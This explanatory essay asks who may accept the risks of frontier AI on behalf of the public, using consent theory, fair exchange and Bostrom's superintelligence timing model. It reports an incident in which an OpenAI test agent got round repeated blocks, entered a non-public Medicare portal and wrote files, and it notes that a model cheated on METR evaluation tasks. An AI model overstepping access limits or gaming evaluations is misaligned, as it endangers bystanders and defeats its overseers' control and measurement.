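# Who may accept the risks of frontier AI for people who cannot assess them

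## What it means to accept a risk for someone else

Frontier AI refers to the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies build these models and decide, with some government oversight, how much danger is tolerable before they train, test or publicly release a model. Most of the people a failure could hurt take no part in those decisions and could not easily check them, because few people outside the companies have the evidence and skills to judge what a frontier model might do. Philosophers and regulators faced much the same problem earlier with nuclear waste, chemicals and new medicines, and many of the terms for discussing it come from those cases.

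An incident in Australia in 2026 illustrates most of the problem on a small scale. On 18 June OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was training and testing an experimental model that it did not intend to release and that lacked some of the safeguards on its public products. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reproduces much of the company's later statement. According to the statement, the model's task was to find out how much government spends per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victorian communities. The model was working as an agent, meaning that it took many steps without a person directing each one. It had trouble finding the figure and was repeatedly blocked, but it got round the blocks and gained access to the non-public side of a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's national health insurance scheme. There it opened internal files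 and wrote others. OpenAI says it neither authorised nor intended this.

The agent is not known to have hurt anyone. Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said in his *Press conference* (2026) on 24 September that the portal held non-sensitive information, such as spending statistics, and that there was no evidence of any effect on individuals. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reported that OpenAI's own review found no sign of access to patient records.

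Much of the government's anger concerned the delay. OpenAI found the incident in August while reviewing old training runs, which it was doing because its agents had broken into Hugging Face, an American technology firm. Documents tabled in the Australian parliament, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) arranges as a timeline, show that OpenAI's security team had a record of the incident by 12 August. The company told the government on 10 September, twelve weeks after the event, by emailing an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, first saw the email the next day, and the Prime Minister's office learned of it nine days after it arrived. OpenAI apologised in writing on 28 September in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and offered to work with Australia on how developers and governments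 should identify and disclose such behaviour.

On 6 October Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, appeared before a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026), he opened with an apology, called the company's response "not good enough", and said that OpenAI had learned to inform people even when it had incomplete information. By then a government taskforce was at work, and Albanese had promised to seek urgent advice on whether anyone had committed an offence. These responses all came afterwards, and none of these accounts records anyone in Australia having a say before the model started running.

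### Who is exposed, who decides and who benefits

Hermansson and Hansson (2007), in *A Three-Party Model Tool for Ethical Risk Analysis*, sort the parties to a risk decision into three roles: those exposed to the risk, those who make the decision, and those who benefit. They draw seven ethical questions from the relations between these roles. Hansson (2018), in *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)*, makes this sorting the first step of a longer method. He treats the roles as distinct, but one person can hold more than one. A lone mountaineer holds all three, and her climb raises few questions for anyone else. The next steps are to look for ethically troubling combinations of roles, then to weigh the risks and benefits for each person and examine how they are distributed.

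In the Medicare case, the party that took the risk and those who stood to benefit were almost entirely separate from those exposed to it. OpenAI chose to run a model with live internet access and reduced safeguards. The company and its future customers stood to benefit, since it describes these research tasks as a way to make its models more useful to people. The risk fell on Services Australia and, through it, on the people who rely on Medicare. When a journalist asked Albanese how many of the country's 27 million people the incident had affected, he answered, reasonably, that there was no evidence of any. That answer concerned actual harm, but exposure also includes anyone who may suffer if the risk materialises, and on 18 June nobody could have said how far into the agency's systems the agent would get.

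Because OpenAI had not released the model, the model had no users outside the company. Everyone exposed to its risks, apart from OpenAI's staff, was therefore a bystander, someone who neither uses the system nor works for those who build or deploy it. An Australian who used ChatGPT every day was as much a bystander as one who had never used a chatbot.

Once a company releases a model, the roles spread out more. The table fills them in for three ordinary cases.

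| Exposed person | What the exposure is | Who decides | Who benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| User, such as a patient who asks a chatbot about a medicine | Bad advice, loss of private data, and any wider harm the model does | The developer decides on release; the user decides only whether to use the product | The user, through the service; the developer, through fees and data |
| Employee, such as a nurse whose hospital installs an AI agent | Errors at work for which the nurse may have to answer, and any wider harm | The developer and the employer; the nurse can object or resign | The employer and the developer; the nurse, if the work gets easier |
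| Bystander, such as a Medicare patient who uses no AI | Harm from an accident or from somebody else's misuse | The developer, within whatever limits the law sets | The developer and its users; the bystander, only so far as the gains spread |

"Any wider harm" in the table refers to model-level risk, which comes from what a model can or tends to do, regardless of who uses it. A user who closes her account escapes the bad advice, but an agent run by someone else could still break into her health insurer. Her decision to use or avoid the product therefore affects her exposure to risk much less than it seems to.

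The benefit to bystanders is real but hard to specify. At the Sydney hearing, Andrew Hastie, an opposition MP, gave Kwon sixty seconds to persuade Australian parents and workers that AI was worth having. Kwon talked about scientific breakthroughs and climate change. Those benefits, if they come, will reach everybody at some later date, whereas the exposure in June affected particular people at a specific time.

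### Consent and risk acceptance

Ethicists call it risk imposition when one person's action exposes another to possible harm. Consent is the most familiar justification for imposing a risk. A surgeon may operate on a patient because the patient agreed to it, but the agreement counts only if it meets certain conditions. The most detailed accounts of these conditions come from medicine and research on human subjects.

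The first condition is disclosure: whoever proposes the risk must say what could go wrong, how likely and how serious it is, and what the alternatives are. The person asked to accept the risk must also understand what she is told, which a dense form in small print does not ensure. She must be competent to weigh the options and make her own decision. Her agreement must be voluntary, free of threats and manipulation. And she must have a real chance to refuse, meaning that refusing would spare her the risk without causing her hardship she could not bear. Many writers treat this last condition as part of voluntariness, but it deserves separate mention in the case of AI, because a person can be under no pressure from anyone and still be unable to avoid the risk.

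Most of the people whose records were behind the Medicare portal met only one condition for consent, competence, and the rest met none. Nobody had disclosed anything to them, so they had nothing to understand, agree to or refuse. The September email helped Services Australia close a security hole, and would have helped more if it had come earlier. But it came too late for consent, because a person cannot consent to a risk after somebody has already exposed her to it.

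Risk managers use similar wording for a different notion, which causes much confusion. In an airline, a hospital or a software company, risk acceptance is a decision to go ahead with a known remaining risk. Staff list the hazards, add safeguards and estimate the remaining danger. Someone with the authority to do so then signs off, often after comparing the estimate with a risk threshold, a limit the organisation has stated in advance. This process is sensible because it makes someone consider the remaining danger and identifies who made the decision. But the organisation running the activity is the one accepting the risk, and the person who signs off does not have to be exposed to it or to have asked the people who are.

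OpenAI's statement that the model took actions "that we had not authorised it to take" illustrates the gap between a company accepting a risk and those exposed to it agreeing. If OpenAI had authorised those actions, its records would have contained a sign-off, but Services Australia would still not have agreed to anything. IT-Online reports that OpenAI has paused training and evaluation with tool use for its most capable models until it is confident that additional safeguards are in place. When it resumes, it will likewise have accepted the remaining risk on the basis of its own confidence, perhaps with great care.

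It is doubtful that OpenAI even accepted the risk in June in the risk manager's sense, which requires knowing about the risk. If nobody at the company had considered that a model looking up spending on skin medicines might break into a government server, the company imposed a risk on others without accepting it. This is arguably worse than accepting it knowingly, because an organisation that signs off on a risk can at least explain afterwards what it weighed.

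When a developer or a regulator calls a risk "acceptable", the people exposed to it may have agreed to it, but far more often somebody else has looked at the risk on their behalf and decided to proceed.

### Why outsiders cannot assess the risk

Giving people the facts and letting them judge is difficult for model-level risk, first because most of the evidence is private. Australia learned of the June incident because OpenAI told it, and Albanese said the investigation would also examine why the government's own systems had missed the breach. The government also relied on OpenAI for part of the description, which later changed. In an email of 10 September, quoted by Information Age, OpenAI said there was no evidence that the model had accessed credentials. The later account that IT-Online reproduces lists credentials among the things the model retrieved from Services Australia. Further review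 may well explain the difference, but a member of the public has no way to tell.

Independent testing helps, though less than one might hope. METR, a nonprofit research group, evaluates frontier models for dangerous capabilities. It judged an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, to be a low-risk step beyond its predecessors on two dangers: the automation of AI research and "rogue replication", in which a model copies itself and runs outside human control. In the same post, METR disclosed that it had worked under a non-disclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had required review and approval of the text. METR deserves credit for disclosing this, but a reader still has to take the verdict largely on trust, because METR relied partly on information that the reader may not see.

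The methods are a second obstacle. METR's best-known measure is the 50% time horizon. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains it as the estimated time a human would need for tasks that the agent completes half the time. It does not measure risk, or how long the agent can keep running, which is what the name suggests to most people. Judging whether a model that can do a day's work might cause a disaster also requires a theory of how disasters would happen, what could prevent them, and who would try to cause them.

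On 26 June 2026, eight days after the Medicare incident, METR (2026) published its results for another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The model had cheated on some of the tasks, and METR had to decide how to score those attempts. It reported the result of each choice:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon (point estimate) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
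| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range in which METR considers its tasks reliable |

At forty hours a week, the three estimates range from a day and a half of work to nearly seven weeks, and the interval around the middle estimate extends beyond five years. That interval is so wide because discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative. METR does not regard any of the three estimates as a robust measurement. It instead judged the model's abilities from the long-term trend in AI and from other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had shared.

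These numbers come from one team and one set of tests, yet two evaluators who preferred different scoring rules could have published estimates more than twenty times apart without either making an error. The choice of rule depends partly on what the estimate is for. Counting cheating as failure makes sense if the aim is to learn how much honest work the model can do for an employer. Someone who worries about agents that get round restrictions may care more about what the model can achieve by any route, since the agent in the Medicare portal was pursuing its assigned question by a route nobody had allowed. A lay reader cannot settle which rule fits the danger, and experts have not settled it either.

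Even if experts agreed on a single number, it could be wrong. Decision theorists distinguish decisions under risk, where the probabilities are known, from decisions under uncertainty, where they are not. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, observes that people commonly treat a case as one of risk once experts have supplied exact probabilities. He thinks this is a mistake unless one is certain that the experts are right, because experts have been wrong before and a rational decision-maker allows for the chance that they are wrong again. His example is the estimated effect of low doses of radiation, on which there is far more data than on the behaviour of frontier models. The advice applies to AI companies as much as to the public, since by the available record OpenAI took nearly eight weeks to find out what its own model had done in June.

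### Incapacity and lack of information

The idea that the public needs somebody to decide for it, as an unconscious patient does, rests on a natural but misleading comparison with medicine.

A doctor treating an accident victim in a coma cannot get the patient's consent, however clearly the doctor explains the treatment. The same is true of a newborn or a person with advanced dementia. Someone must choose, because delay is also a choice with consequences, so a proxy decides for the patient, under rules about whether to follow the patient's likely wishes or do what is best for the patient. This arrangement is justified because the patient is unable to decide.

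Most patients, by contrast, can decide once somebody explains the options, even if they cannot read a scan or say how an anaesthetic works. A surgeon who operated on such a patient without asking, because she would not have followed the details, would have wronged her even if the operation went well. Doctors are expected to give a competent adult the information she lacks and then respect her decision.

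Nearly all adults exposed to the risks of frontier AI are in the same position as the second patient. Some people are not, chiefly children, but children already have parents and guardians to decide for them, and nobody has appointed an AI company to do so.

A defender of proxies can fairly reply that frontier AI differs from surgery. The surgeon can state the odds from the records of many earlier operations, she treats one patient at a time, and the patient can leave. With a frontier model, the evidence is secret or disputed, and millions of people may be exposed with no way to leave. If the missing information cannot reach them in a usable form, they may be as unable to decide as the man in the coma, however capable they are. Somebody will decide anyway, because holding a technology back also has drawbacks, some of which would fall on the same people.

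This reply shows that individual consent is hard to get, not that the people exposed have lost their standing to decide. They are ignorant partly because the companies choose what to publish, and a company that withholds evidence is badly placed to use other people's ignorance to justify deciding for them. Competent adults also have views on questions that need no technical training, such as how bad a given loss would be or what benefit would justify a risk. The Straits Times cites a JWS Research survey from August in which 44 per cent of Australians saw AI as a risk, 17 per cent saw it as an opportunity, 28 per cent were conflicted and only 10 per cent were unsure. These answers are neither consent nor refusal, and they may rest on poor information, but they do express views. Unlike the man in the coma, people who hold such views can also choose who speaks for them and dismiss a representative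 who does it badly.

The medical argument for proxies therefore does not apply to frontier AI without changes, and anyone who proposes to accept its risks for competent adults needs a different justification.

There are five main views on who may accept a risk for someone else. The strictest is that only the people exposed to the risk may accept it. A more permissive view is that anyone may impose the risk if doing so benefits those people on average, with each possible outcome weighted by its likelihood. Some would let developers decide, provided that they act as trustees, who must use their power for others' benefit and answer for how they use it. Others would leave the decision to public authorities, as most countries do with the safety of aircraft and medicines. And some would give it to representatives drawn from the affected public, who would study the evidence and decide for everyone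 else.

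## The view that only the people exposed may accept the risk

People who hold the strictest of the five views think that anyone who endangers others should have to ask them first, as a surgeon does. On this view, a company needs permission from each person it would expose to a risk, even if it means well and thinks harm is unlikely.

This view gets most of its authority from medicine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* describes how, during the twentieth century, informed consent replaced an older ethos that the doctor knew best. The Nuremberg Code, a response to Nazi medical experiments, called the voluntary consent of the human subject "absolutely essential". An AI company that expects the public to accept its judgement about danger is asking for a kind of trust that patients are no longer expected to give their doctors.

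### A right against exposure

The argument for extending consent from harm to risk usually starts with Russian roulette. In Smith's example (*Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition*, 2024), a man loads one chamber of a revolver, spins the cylinder, aims at a sleeping neighbour's head and pulls the trigger. The chamber is empty and the neighbour sleeps on. Smith calls this a "pure" risk, a term from Judith Jarvis Thomson's *Imposing Risks* (1985), because it does no harm and causes no fear. The neighbour still has a complaint of his own, beyond the general one that the man behaved badly. No amount of amusement could justify the game, anyone present could use force to stop it, and the state could punish the man afterwards. Smith takes these as signs that the man has infringed a right. Because the man did no harm, the obvious candidate is a right not to be exposed to the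 risk.

One might object that a risk which never materialises takes nothing from anybody. In *Risk and Rights*, Steigleder (2012) describes the legal philosopher Stephen Perry's version of this objection. Suppose that about a quarter of the men who breathe a certain toxin at work will develop a severe lung disease. If the world is deterministic, each man's constitution already settles whether he will fall ill. The 25 per cent figure then describes what we do not know about the group and changes nothing in any man's body. Perry concludes that risks are not harms, but he does not conclude that anyone may impose them. He argues that people have a second-order interest in the safety of their basic interest in staying unharmed, and that rights can protect this second-order interest too.

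If he is right, OpenAI may have wronged people in the Medicare case even though no one was harmed. Those who rely on the agency could object that nobody asked them before putting them at risk, and their objection would be more or less serious depending on how much danger they were in.

Consent also avoids the need, under other standards, to set one level of acceptable risk for everyone, because a cautious person can refuse a risk that a bolder one accepts. A central body that imposes risks on people must justify its decisions, and MacLean (1982), in *Risk and Consent*, thinks the consent of those affected is the most promising justification. He doubts that appeals to justice, rights or efficiency will do much to determine how safe is safe enough.

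### Why unanimous consent is out of reach

If every exposed person must agree, any one of them can veto the risk. Suppose each of *n* people refuses with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that all of them agree is then (1 − *p*)^*n*. The table uses *p* = 0.001, so each person is 99.9 per cent likely to agree.

| People whose consent is needed | Expected refusals | Chance that everyone agrees |
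|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 37% |
| 10,000 | 10 | 0.0045%, or about 1 in 22,000 |
| 27 million, the population of Australia | 27,000 | A decimal point followed by more than 11,000 zeros |

If each of 10,000 people independently has a one in a thousand chance of refusing, the chance that all of them accept is 0.999^10,000, or about 0.00005. For the group to have an even chance of agreeing unanimously, each member's chance of refusing would have to fall to about one in 14,000. People who hear the same news tend to decide alike, though, and if all 10,000 always made the same decision, the chance of agreement would be 99.9 per cent. But a single determined objector can block the project, and so can someone who does not mind the risk but holds out for payment. A refusal rate of one in a thousand is also very low for a technology that 44 per cent of Australians told pollsters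 they saw as a risk.

The same reasoning would rule out most of ordinary life. Hansson points out that under a rule of actual consent, you could veto his driving in your town and he could veto your heating your house with coal. Everyone would end up blocking everyone else, in what he calls "a society of stalemates". Steigleder cites Samuel Scheffler's *The Role of Consent in the Legitimation of Risky Activity* (1985) among the works supporting a similar conclusion, that an unqualified right against risk would require drastic restrictions on freedom of action. In an example from Thomson's essay, a woman turns on her stove and accidentally causes her neighbour's death. Thomson holds that the woman ought not to have caused the death but was permitted to turn on the stove. If both judgements are correct, a right not to be killed does not include a right to forbid everything that might kill.

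Often an agent cannot ask for consent because it cannot identify the people at risk. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick (1974) considers a ban on all acts that might cross another person's boundaries without prior consent. He notes that an agent may know that somebody will be the victim but be unable to find out who, or unable to do so without a ruinously expensive survey. This problem is acute for frontier AI. On 18 June, OpenAI could not have asked Services Australia for permission because it did not know that its model would go there.

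Defenders of consent can reasonably reply that the stalemate argument rules out requiring consent for every risky act, but does not show that frontier AI should be exempt. Society would survive if a few companies had to leave a model untrained, but not if nobody could cook or drive. The vetoes would not cancel out either, because leaving a model untrained usually exposes nobody to a new danger, although some people would miss the benefits. But defenders then need a principle that allows people to cook and drive without the consent of everyone exposed, and does not allow companies to train frontier models on the same terms.

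### Why medical consent does not transfer to groups

Hansson also thinks that, even if the numbers were manageable, informed consent would fail for decisions that affect people collectively, though it suits dealings with individuals, such as patients. No one can say precisely who belongs to the affected group, and it is unrealistic to give each member a veto over, say, an engineering project. His main complaint is that consent comes too late. People can only accept or refuse a finished proposal, when they ought to help work out the alternatives. He allows that consent may still suit a company's relations with individual customers and employees.

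The complaint about timing applies well to AI. If OpenAI had put its experimental model to a vote in June, Australians could have approved or rejected it, but they would have had no say in whether it needed live internet access or which safeguards it could do without. Those choices did the most to determine the danger.

In *Informed consent in the fields of medical and technological practice*, Asveld (2006) reaches a related conclusion by comparing the two fields. Most patients share their doctor's aim of curing them, so a consent form need only cover the treatment. With technology, people dispute the aim itself. In her example, some opponents of 3G phone masts thought the existing network was good enough and the new one a luxury for addicted consumers. Medicines also go through controlled tests and have narrowly defined uses, whereas most technologies reach the public without such controls.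 For technology, she recommends a more extensive procedure than medicine uses, in which each individual has less decisive authority.

That loss of individual authority is considerable, but Asveld does not leave the whole decision to experts. She separates estimating a risk from judging whether it is worth taking, which she considers a moral question that lay people have as much right to speak on as engineers. Her argument counts against the individual veto and in favour of giving the public a say in what a technology is for.

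### What implied and hypothetical consent leave out

MacLean accepts that nobody can obtain actual consent to decisions that affect large numbers of people, and he considers other kinds of consent and what a reasonable person would agree to. He describes three models, each better able to justify centralised decisions than the one before, but also more controversial. The same trade-off appears in the move from actual to implied to hypothetical consent.

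A person who gives actual consent agrees to something in particular. She can attach conditions and often change her mind, and she keeps the authority to decide throughout.

Implied consent is consent inferred from conduct. Someone who knowingly buys a house beside a chemical works has arguably accepted some of the danger. But other people then decide what her behaviour meant and how much it covered, and the inference is fair only if she could have done otherwise without undue hardship. A company can at least point to a user's click through a chatbot's terms of service, but a bystander has done nothing comparable. An Australian who enrolled in Medicare in the 1990s was seeking health insurance, and it would be absurd to treat her enrolment as agreement to experiments by an American software company.

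Voting might also be a sign of implied consent, since the consent of the governed makes a democratic government legitimate. But MacLean (1986) observes in *Consent and the Justification of Risk Analysis* that even in a democracy, it is hard to say what counts as consent when opinions are divided. A vote for a party that later permits a risk is weak evidence that the voter accepted the risk, and a vote for the other side is even weaker evidence.

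Hypothetical consent is the consent a person would give under stated conditions, so it does not depend on anything she has said or done. It can justify far more than actual consent can, because the decision can go ahead even if she refuses. For the same reason, it has none of the authority of her actual agreement.

### Exempting very small risks

A simpler repair still requires actual consent, but only for risks above some size, so cooking would need nobody's permission. Nozick considers basing the limit on expected harm, the probability of a harm multiplied by its severity, so that more severe harms would require consent at lower probabilities. He finds no principled way to set the figure. On the natural-rights view he is examining, stealing even a penny violates the owner's rights, so there is no minimum harm from which to derive a minimum risk.

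Smith shows that any purely numerical limit also gives the wrong answer in some cases. Suppose the limit is one in 500,000, and the man in the earlier example picks his revolver at random from 100,000 six-chamber revolvers, only one of which holds a bullet. The chance of a shot is then one in 600,000, which is below the limit, but it would still be wrong for him to aim at his neighbour and pull the trigger.

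Smith takes another case from the philosopher David McCarthy. A man can dump a toxic chemical in a pond that he shares with one neighbour, who then faces a one-in-a-thousand chance of harmful exposure, or in a river, where each of a million people downstream faces a one-in-a-million chance. A limit on each person's risk set between these figures protects the neighbour but nobody on the river. Yet if the risks are independent, the chance that dumping in the river harms at least one person is about 63 per cent (Smith gives 64). Such a limit can therefore favour spreading danger widely, and a failure of frontier AI might well spread harm that widely.

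Small risks also add up across many acts. Nozick observes that the total can be dangerous even when no single act is risky enough to cause worry, and that no single actor is then responsible for it. A thousand training runs, each with a one in ten thousand chance of a serious accident, together have almost a one in ten chance of producing at least one. If each developer judged only its own run, they could all claim the exemption.

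McCarthy himself would drop the limit. He argues that every imposed risk infringes a right, but that good enough reasons can outweigh the infringement. Smith thinks this makes rights too easy to override, because wanting toast would then be enough to outweigh a neighbour's right not to face a tiny risk of fire.

Smith proposes to measure some risks by how abnormal the harm would be, instead of how improbable. If a toaster starts a fatal fire, people want to know what went wrong, such as faulty wiring or a gas leak. If a man dies in a game of Russian roulette, his death needs no special explanation, however many revolvers were on the table. On this account, people have a right not to be exposed to a risk if the harm would be a fairly normal result of the act. Spreading such a risk over a group does not remove it, because if it would be normal for some member of the group to be harmed, there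 must be at least one particular member for whom harm would be normal.

This test distinguishes the stove from the revolver better than any numerical threshold does, but it becomes harder for AI developers to pass once similar incidents have occurred. Before 2026, a company could have said that a model which broke into a government server while looking up drug spending was behaving very abnormally. Now that OpenAI knows of the Medicare incident and the intrusion at Hugging Face, another break-in by an agent with internet access and reduced safeguards would need much less explanation, even if it remained improbable in any single run. The test works less well for catastrophes. A catastrophe may require a long chain of unusual events, and it would then count as abnormal however many people it killed. Smith allows a limit on probability in addition to his own, but a developer who relies on one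 must show that the risk is small, and the measurements available for frontier models are too uncertain for that.

### Agreeing to a rule

One could ask people to accept a rule once instead of asking for their consent to every act. Nozick reports the legal scholar Charles Fried's suggestion that people would agree to a system in which they may impose "normal" risks of death on one another. Each person would gain the freedom to do risky things for his own ends and grant everybody else the same freedom. Most people would probably accept that bargain for driving, and it spares them from seeking permission for every journey.

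The bargain works for driving because the freedom is useful to nearly everyone who grants it. A rule that lets anyone train frontier models would give everyone the same permission, but only a few companies could use it. A nurse who accepted the rule would take on a real risk in return for a permission of no practical value to her. She would also have trouble understanding what she had accepted, because a rule about next year's models would cover abilities that nobody can yet describe.

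People need to accept a rule only once, but if all 10,000 must accept it, they are no more likely to agree than they were for a single act. If a majority adopts it, the minority has not consented, and the rule needs some other source of authority over them.

Steigleder holds that people can reasonably claim a right not to be exposed to relevant risks without sufficient reasons, and that those who act can reasonably claim a right, within limits, to impose some risks. If a general ban on an act would inappropriately restrict people's freedom, the act is permissible within those limits. If a general permission would inappropriately damage people's well-being, anyone who imposes the risk needs sufficient reasons. Cooking seems to belong in the first group. Running an autonomous agent with weakened safeguards on the open internet belongs in the second, since a ban would barely affect most people's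 lives. A developer would have to give reasons for running one but would not need everyone's agreement.

### Fair exchange and frontier AI

Hansson also starts from a right not to be exposed to risk, but he treats it as a *prima facie* right, one that holds unless something overrides it. He works out what could override it by correcting a series of simpler rules.

Hansson rejects the rule that a risk is acceptable whenever a benefit outweighs it, because that rule lets one person be endangered for another's profit. He tries requiring the benefit to go to the person exposed, but this would end road traffic, because strangers who drive through Stockholm endanger him and do nothing for him. He therefore lets people exchange the same risk, so that they may drive near him if he may drive near them. This is still too narrow for a modern economy. One factory may pollute the air of people who do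 not use its product but do use the product of a second factory, whose neighbours use only the first factory's product. To allow such exchanges, Hansson requires only that the risk belong to a social system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage.

He then imagines a society in which a lower class does all the dangerous work and lives only slightly better than it would outside society. Everyone benefits from this system, but it is plainly unfair. He therefore adds that the system must be equitable and give each person a fair share of its advantages. The entry on risk in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that such a system can also be required to remove, or compensate for, inequalities caused by disease and disability. This matters for Medicare because sick people depend on it more than healthy people do.

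Fair exchange avoids the stalemate because it removes the exposed person's veto. She is still entitled to a justification addressed to her. Hansson's principle requires a company to show why exposing this particular person is acceptable, whereas ordinary risk-benefit analysis requires it to show only that total benefits exceed total risks. This still gives her much less than the strict view would, since she may find the reasons poor and be exposed anyway.

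Frontier AI probably does not meet even this weaker condition for bystanders. The June incident is the clearest case. The Australians whose health agency the model entered had no definite share in whatever OpenAI learned, and they could not impose a similar risk on the company in return, so the incident, taken by itself, was hardly an exchange.

OpenAI could answer that no one should judge a single run by itself. People who benefit from vaccines, electricity and air travel rarely bore the risks of developing them, and AI research could be seen as part of the same long exchange between strangers. This argument has some force because Hansson's principle applies to systems, and he designed it to allow indirect exchanges. But if membership of a beneficial society were enough, the principle would permit almost any new danger. The lower class he describes is also better off inside its society than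 outside, and he still thinks its members have a complaint. A bystander can likewise accept that technology has improved her life and still ask whether this added risk improves it further, and whether her share of the gain is fair.

At present, whether the exchange is fair to the bystander depends heavily on forecasts. It may come to look fair if the breakthroughs that Kwon described in Sydney arrive and spread widely, but until then she has only the prospect of benefit. A user who gets daily help from a model is much closer to meeting Hansson's condition, at least for the ordinary risks of the product. Developers could make the exchange fairer to the bystander by reducing her exposure and by binding themselves to pay for damage and share the gains. Without such commitments, a company that relies on fair exchange is asking her to bear the risk now for benefits she may never receive.

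## The view that expected benefit to the exposed is enough

A more permissive view allows a company or government to impose a risk without asking the people exposed, if doing so improves each person's prospects, weighting each possible outcome by its probability. A well-informed person looking after her own interests would then agree to the risk, so the decision-maker can claim her hypothetical consent. On this view, it matters little who decides, because anyone who works out the prospects correctly should get the same answer.

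Allowing a risk when each exposed person can expect to benefit avoids the stalemate that unanimous consent produces, since nobody can block such a risk. It also protects each person better than ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which compares only total benefits and harms.

Bostrom, a philosopher known mainly for warning that AI could destroy humanity, has made the most detailed calculation of this kind for AI. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he calculates when people now alive would do best to launch a superintelligence, roughly an AI that far surpasses humans in almost every field. He compares humanity to a patient with advanced heart disease. Without a bypass operation, the patient can expect to live several months, with a small but growing chance of dying each day. The operation might kill him at once, but if it works he gains many years in better health. The heart disease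 stands for ageing and illness, and the operation stands for superintelligence, which might cure both. Bostrom thinks the usual comparison with Russian roulette is misleading, because everyone alive today will die anyway.

Anyone who thinks expected benefit is enough needs a calculation like Bostrom's, though Bostrom himself does not conclude that developers may go ahead.

### How much risk would be worth taking

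Let *p* be the probability that launching superintelligence now kills everyone, *L*₁ the years of life that a survivor could expect, and *L*₀ the years that the same person could expect without it. Dying at once adds no years, so the launch gives each person an expected (1 − *p*) × *L*₁ years. It lengthens her expected life if

(1 − *p*) × *L*₁ > *L*₀, which means *p* < 1 − *L*₀/*L*₁.

Bostrom sets *L*₀ at 40 years and *L*₁ at 1,400. The limit on *p* is then 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 per cent.

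His inputs are consistent with the statistics he cites. World life expectancy at birth is about 73 and the median age is a little over 30, and he rounds the difference to 40. For *L*₁ he assumes that medicine would keep everyone's annual risk of death at that of a healthy person in their early twenties in a rich country, which he puts at 0.05 to 0.08 per cent. This implies a life expectancy of 1,250 to 2,000 years and a limit of 97 to 98 per cent. The limit changes little within this range, but it depends heavily on the assumption that superintelligence would stop ageing. If superintelligence added only 20 years, so that *L*₁ was 60, the limit would fall to 33 per cent.

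The limit also falls if people care more about the near future than about distant centuries. Several of Bostrom's later models discount future years at 3 per cent a year. At that rate, an expected 40 years is worth about 18 undiscounted years and an expected 1,400 is worth about 33, so the limit drops from 97 to 44 per cent. If life after the launch were also twice as good, the limit would rise to 72 per cent. The limit depends heavily on these inputs, and people can reasonably disagree about all of them.

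### When to launch and when to pause

Developers could also launch later, once safety research has made the system less dangerous. In Bostrom's basic timing model, that research reduces the risk by a fixed fraction each year, while everybody faces a constant yearly chance of dying from other causes. Call this chance *m*₀ (1/40, or 2.5 per cent), the chance after a successful launch *m*₁ (1/1,400), and the continuous rate at which the risk declines *r*. His equations imply that people should wait until the risk has fallen to

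(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*)

and then launch. The table shows the results for several rates of progress.

| Yearly reduction in risk | Risk at which to launch | Wait if the risk starts at 20% | Wait if it starts at 50% | Wait if it starts at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None | 14 years |
| 5% | 32% | None | 9 years | 18 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years |
| 50% | 3% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

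The longest waits come when safety research moves at a moderate pace, because waiting achieves little when research is slow, and the work is soon done when it is fast. If research achieved nothing, the acceptable launch risk would go back up to 97 per cent, because waiting would only lead to more deaths.

The model probably overestimates the harm from a short delay. At a death rate of 2.5 per cent, about 200 million of the world's roughly eight billion people would die in the first year, but Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to 62 million a year. The model also spreads deaths evenly over time, whereas most people now alive are young enough to survive a wait of several years. A more realistic death rate would generally favour longer waits than those in the table.

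A more elaborate version separates the time it takes to develop superintelligence from any deliberate pause before its launch. Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after a system exists, when researchers can test it and use it in their work. He assumes weeks or months of very rapid progress, then about a year of fast progress, several years at a moderate pace, and very slow progress after that. He sums up the result as "swift to harbor, slow to berth": the best pause usually lasts from a few months to a few years, and it can even make sense to speed up development to reach the most productive period of safety research sooner.

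Bostrom also models a developer who does not know how dangerous its system is but can test it. A system with an 80 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe has an 80 per cent chance of failing each test. Such tests can identify a very dangerous system, but they cannot reliably distinguish a 10 per cent risk from a 20 per cent one. The developer's best policy is to launch soon if the tests go well and wait if they do not. Bostrom notes that testing is of little use unless the people in charge are willing to act on the results.

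He acknowledges several limits. The paper counts only the interests of people who already exist and leaves out more exotic considerations, such as the moral status of digital minds. In its models, one decision-maker sets the timing, which nobody can do in reality. He says the analysis does not on its own support any particular policy.

### One decision for people with different amounts to lose

The go/no-go rule uses an average of 40 remaining years of life, but the view under discussion requires a benefit to each person. The table applies the rule to people with different numbers of years left.

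| Years left without superintelligence | Highest acceptable risk if survivors get 80 years | Highest acceptable risk if survivors get 1,400 years |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 90% | 99% |
| 40 | 50% | 97% |
| 60 | 25% | 96% |
| 80 | 0% | 94% |

If survivors would get 80 years and the risk is 50 per cent, everyone can expect 40 years. An old man with 8 years left gains 32, and a young woman with 60 left loses 20. If the launch must benefit everybody, the people with most to lose set the limit, and no risk is acceptable because a small child who could expect 80 years anyway has nothing to gain. This is still a veto, but it depends on the child's prospects instead of on anyone's refusal. If a benefit to the average person is enough, the launch can go ahead at any risk below 50 per cent, but some young people bear a risk that is bad for them, and the decision-maker cannot claim that they would rationally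 agree.

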